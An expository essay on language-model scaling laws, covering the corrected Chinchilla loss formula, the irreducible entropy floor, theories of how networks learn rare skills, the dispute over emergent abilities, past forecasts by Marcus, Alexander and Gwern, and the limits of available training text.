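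The constants that Hoffmann's team published turned out to be slightly wrong. In Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team then confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula, in nats per token, is

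L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Hoffmann's team used its findings to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075, so its predicted loss is 1.974 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token, of which only 8% is above the floor E. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would take about 100 times as much computation to train. Its predicted loss is 1.886 nats per token, which is only 4% lower than Chinchilla's but 56% closer to the floor.

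A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. Gopher, an earlier model than Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Both models learned only by predicting text, and training them took about the same amount of computation. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 nats, 0.026 more than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher.

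### What the floor limits

Nobody can measure the irreducible entropy directly, so it has to be estimated by fitting a curve to models' losses. The original fit gave 1.69 nats, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Chinchilla is 0.16 nats above the irreducible entropy according to their fit, compared with 0.23 according to the original.

More recent models may be closer. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested base models on web pages from August 2026, which most of the models could not have seen in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, 0.334 nats per byte, and their best estimate of the floor was 0.317. Their plausible range for the floor runs from 0.260 up to the lowest loss they measured, so the best model's reducible loss could be anything from almost nothing to 22% of its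 total loss.

A model whose loss is close to the floor predicts text almost as well as possible, but the floor doesn't measure how much there is to know. Suppose a worksheet asks for 37 × 48, and its author chose the four digits at random. Even a perfect mathematician would have a loss of about 13 bits on those digits, because nothing earlier on the page determines them. The mathematician would then predict the answer, 1,776, with no loss. The 13 bits are part of the irreducible entropy, and they are the same whether or not the predictor can multiply. Learning to multiply lowers only the loss on the answer, which is reducible.

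Much of the floor is of this kind. A model may be unable to guess whether a writer will begin a conclusion with "so" or "therefore" and still get the conclusion right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more context would remove and a subjective part that would remain. Training a larger model on the same kind of text shrinks neither part. This limit matters to anyone who needs to predict a particular writer's choices, but learning physics doesn't require predicting which synonym a textbook will use next.

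### The last sliver of loss

The optimists' argument has never been only that loss will keep falling. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft by the blogger also known as nostalgebraist, restates it in four steps:

1. Larger models and more text will keep lowering the loss, with no new ideas needed.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the irreducible entropy of text.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics, for example, or play every part in a debate among leading economists.
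4. The abilities arrive early enough on the way down to matter.

In 2021 nost accepted everything except the claim that models gain the abilities early enough. Most of the abilities people care about might be "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss". Reaching them might take a model ten times larger or one larger by a factor with a hundred zeros, and we can't tell which from an argument about perfect prediction.

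It is easy to see how important abilities could occupy so little of the loss. Imagine that one token in 100,000 depends on a mathematical derivation, and that a model which masters this kind of derivation saves 4 bits on each such token, by raising the probability it gives to the right answer from 1/16 to 1. Its average loss falls by

4 bits / 100,000 = 0.00004 bits per token.

By the corrected formula, enlarging Chinchilla by about 0.1% would lower the loss by the same amount. The uncertainty about the floor is roughly a thousand times that amount. Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 bits above the floor, enough to account for more than 5,000 skills of this size, and nobody could tell from the average loss how many of them the model had.

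This is a good objection to anyone who infers understanding from a low loss, but a weaker reason to think that a model can't learn the skill. Measured only on the tokens that depend on the derivation, the improvement would be 4 bits per token, which is more than Chinchilla's whole average loss.

### How a network can learn something rare

Training also responds to errors on individual tokens. A trillion tokens of text would contain ten million examples of the imaginary derivation, and mastering it would save 40 million bits in total. Common patterns produce much stronger corrections at first, but those corrections shrink as the model learns the patterns. A growing share of the remaining errors can then be fixed only by learning harder skills.

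*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern wrote in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3, argues that the last bits of prediction error are the deepest, because a model can remove them only by reasoning about what the text describes. A model learns spelling and other easy lessons first, and these reduce its error by whole bits per character. Later lessons reduce it far less. A model that correctly predicts whether Janelle is "he" or "she" in a sentence about ice cream gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, and keeping track of whether a person in the text is dead gains even less.

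He adds that a network may start by memorizing sums and later switch to a method because, as Chiang noted, the rules of arithmetic take less space than a long list of answers. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, so storing every answer soon becomes impractical.

Before GPT-3, Gwern doubted that this would work in practice. He thought that the necessary text might not exist, or that models might have to be impossibly large. GPT-3's new abilities changed his mind. They were good evidence that some useful abilities arrive well before perfect prediction, but they couldn't show how much more prediction would have to improve before the next ones appeared.

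Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of gradually learning rarer skills into a theory. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, such as a fact or a procedure, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently used units first. If the k-th most common unit matters on a share of tokens proportional to

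1/k^(a+1),

then after the network has learned n units, the loss from those still missing is proportional to 1/n^a. When every unit takes up the same number of parameters, this gives the size term in the scaling law, A/N^a. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines a great many sudden gains.

The researchers tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each task was to say whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each task fairly abruptly, mostly learning the common ones before the rare ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language models. On a few tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, perhaps because predicting those tokens draws on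 several skills.

The theory also predicts that, for data, b should equal a/(a + 1) if every unit needs the same number of examples. With Besiroglu and colleagues' value of a, this gives 0.26, but they measured 0.37. The original, faulty fit had given 0.28, so correcting it weakened the evidence for the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls as training continues. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation that involves no separate skills. It predicts the effect of more data from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much each extra token of context reduces uncertainty about the next token. These predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

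A rough version of Michaud and colleagues' theory helps us judge the last-sliver objection. Suppose a network needs 10,000 examples to learn a skill. If the skill matters on one token in 100,000, the network needs a billion tokens. If the skill matters on one in a billion, the network needs 10 trillion, which is within the range of recent training runs. If the skill matters on one in a trillion, the network needs 10 quadrillion, probably far more text than people have ever published. So the objection is right about sufficiently rare skills, provided that each has to be learned separately.

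Specialized skills in mathematics and programming often build on common ones. A proof in a field with a hundred specialists still uses algebra, induction and proof by contradiction, which appear in thousands of textbooks. A network that has learned these methods may need only a few examples of what is special to the field. The methods don't help it learn a rare fact that follows from nothing else, such as the boiling point of an obscure compound.

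### The dispute over emergent abilities

If networks learn skills one at a time, particular abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported many such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring method had produced many of the jumps.

If a question has a five-digit answer and a partly correct answer gets no credit, a model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

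| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 3% |
| 70% | 0.51 bits | 17% |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 59% |
| 98% | 0.03 bits | 90% |

When a test counts only fully correct answers, a model's accuracy per digit can rise steadily from 50% to 70% while its score stays low, and the model can then seem to acquire arithmetic all at once. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the published results with continuous measures, but allowed that some real jumps might exist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they objected to the claim that such abilities are unpredictable, and did not say that people should stop using all-or-nothing scores. Those scores are still relevant to arithmetic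 because an answer with four correct digits out of five is wrong.

Du and colleagues then found jumps in scores that remained when they changed the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they tested models at different points in training on MMLU and on a collection of Chinese exam questions. Scores began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted correct answers or used the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

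Chance can also affect whether a model learns a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that had the same training data and settings but different random starting values. Some were small models, and others were larger models with some of their parameters reset. On some tasks, most models either learned the skill or failed to, with few in between. This split appeared in the loss as well as in the test scores, and larger models were more likely to learn the skill. A company that trains one very expensive model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

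The dispute established that a model can improve steadily while its test score stays flat, and that it can gain an ability suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. When a model fails at a task, it is therefore unsafe to assume either that a somewhat larger one will also fail or that the next increase in size will bring the missing ability, and forecasters have made both mistakes.

### How the forecasts turned out

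In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described GPT-2 as a failed test of the idea that intelligence can come from data alone. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. When Marcus wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. He concluded that prediction is not the same as understanding, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

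Marcus blamed a learner with almost no built-in concepts of space, time or objects, not the text. In a footnote, he called it absurd to say that a system can't be expected to understand the world from text without images, since people readily understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes. He therefore disagreed with critics who think the knowledge is missing from text.

He was wrong to generalize from GPT-2 to the whole approach, at least for mathematics. Two years later Minerva, which had also learned only to predict text, solved a third of a set of competition problems far harder than counting trophies. His advice to invest in other approaches has held up better, because companies have since added reinforcement learning, code interpreters and proof checkers. Because of these additions, nobody can say how far prediction alone would have gone by 2026.

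nost's forecast was more specific. He predicted that larger models would be very useful but not smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He expected scale mainly to make existing abilities more reliable. He also expected abstract reasoning to remain weak compared with the models' other abilities, and little to come of it. When he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer endorsed all of it, and he added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, showed some sudden improvements at around 100 billion parameters.

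The forecast about abstract reasoning was wrong for finished systems, which have since produced new mathematics. It was probably wrong for base models too, given Minerva and its successors. The claim that scale adds nothing new in kind is harder to judge, because he gave no test for when a more reliable ability becomes a new one. He was right that a simple prompt can make a model seem much less capable than it is. After researchers trained BERT-Large on examples of each task, it did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks OpenAI compared, despite being 500 times smaller.

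*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post of January 2022, doubted that a larger GPT could read about pendulums and work out for itself that the period depends on length, not mass. GPT-3 had answered 35% of a set of multiple-choice physics questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Present systems answer pendulum questions correctly, but their training text states the rule many times, so this hardly tests the forecast. Altered physical laws are a better test, and finished systems now recover many of them using code and simulated experiments. It remains unknown whether a pure text predictor could do so.

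Marcus's most modest forecast was his most successful. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and his colleague Ernest Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning if they had a day with GPT-4. Scott Alexander, who had criticized him on the blog Astral Codex Ten, declined the bet because he expected the same result. GPT-4's confused answer about balancing a cube on a sphere suggests that both were right. However, OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4 and given it images as well as text, so it was not quite the larger GPT-3 that Marcus had in mind.

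Alexander's main reply was that GPT-2's failures could not show that a larger model would fail in the same way. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters and made fewer mistakes, and he saw no reason why the improvement should stop just below human level. He was close to 50-50 on whether scaling would be enough. He also supported his case with a comparison he called irresponsible, between model parameters and brain connections, and with a quiz in which a five-year-old scored 73% and GPT-3 63%. His argument about GPT-2 does not depend on the comparison or the quiz, and it has held up well.

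He also gave five forecasts with probabilities:

- By 2030 a language model will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission (97%).
- By 2030 one will make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old (66%).
- The first system that most people accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI) will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 (90%).
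- That system will also not depend on the hand-built symbolic components that Marcus recommends (66%).
- It will need no further change of paradigm at all (40%).

The improvement since 2022 makes the first forecast seem safe, though it formally depends on what Marcus admits. The second has until 2030 to come true. The other three depend on a system that most people do not yet agree exists, and the last two also depend on definitions. For example, a model's use of the proof checker Lean could count as a symbolic component or an ordinary tool, and reinforcement learning on checked answers could count as a new paradigm or a refinement of the old one.

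Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and calculated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would reach about 1.24. However, the first figure is in bits and the other two are in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by a quarter, not by half. His formula also set no minimum loss, so the loss it predicts falls toward zero as computation increases. Gwern was right that scaling would continue to improve models, and he acknowledged that no one knew which abilities would come next.

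### How much text is left

The corrected formula assumes that every training token is new. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Recent models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, so this estimate leaves room for perhaps another tenfold increase.

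Companies use text faster than the scaling law alone would suggest. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately far exceed it to make small models that are cheap to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 1,800 tokens per parameter.

A model trained on all 300 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would have 15 trillion parameters and take about 46,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla. The corrected formula predicts a loss 0.023 nats (0.033 bits) per token above the floor, which would close about 85% of Chinchilla's gap. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 16 billion parameters. Even if the figure is right, the model could still lack about 800 skills as rare and valuable as the imaginary derivation.

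Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a collection lowered the loss almost as much as the same quantity of new text, and that further passes helped less and less. By this measure, four passes over Epoch's estimated stock would lower the loss almost as much as 1,200 trillion new tokens. But *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that, if models learn separate skills, repeating a collection doesn't add rare skills that are missing from it. If only three documents use a technique, four passes show the model the same three documents four times. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with invented biographies suggest that the model would learn the technique much better from twelve different documents.

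Extra computing power can also help when it is used to train several models separately and average their predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues project that averaging many trillion-parameter models would remove between 13% and 33% of the loss above the floor, depending on the type of model. They extrapolated this from much smaller models, and in most of their comparisons a single larger model still did better with the same computing power.

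Synthetic text, written by other models, can help a model learn more from existing documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found a gain of a factor of about 1.8 with added reasoning, but nobody has shown that this would hold for trillions of tokens.

Mathematics and programming depend much less on the supply of human text. A computer can generate new problems, run programs and check formal proofs, and so produce as many correct training examples as the computing budget allows. A text predictor can learn from these by ordinary next-token prediction, although the text then includes results that no person wrote. The examples must also be varied and difficult enough to teach something new, since more easy sums would add little to a model that can already add. In physics and chemistry, a computer can generate examples wherever the equations are known and solvable. Elsewhere the new text has to come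 from experiments, which are slower and more expensive than writing or computing.
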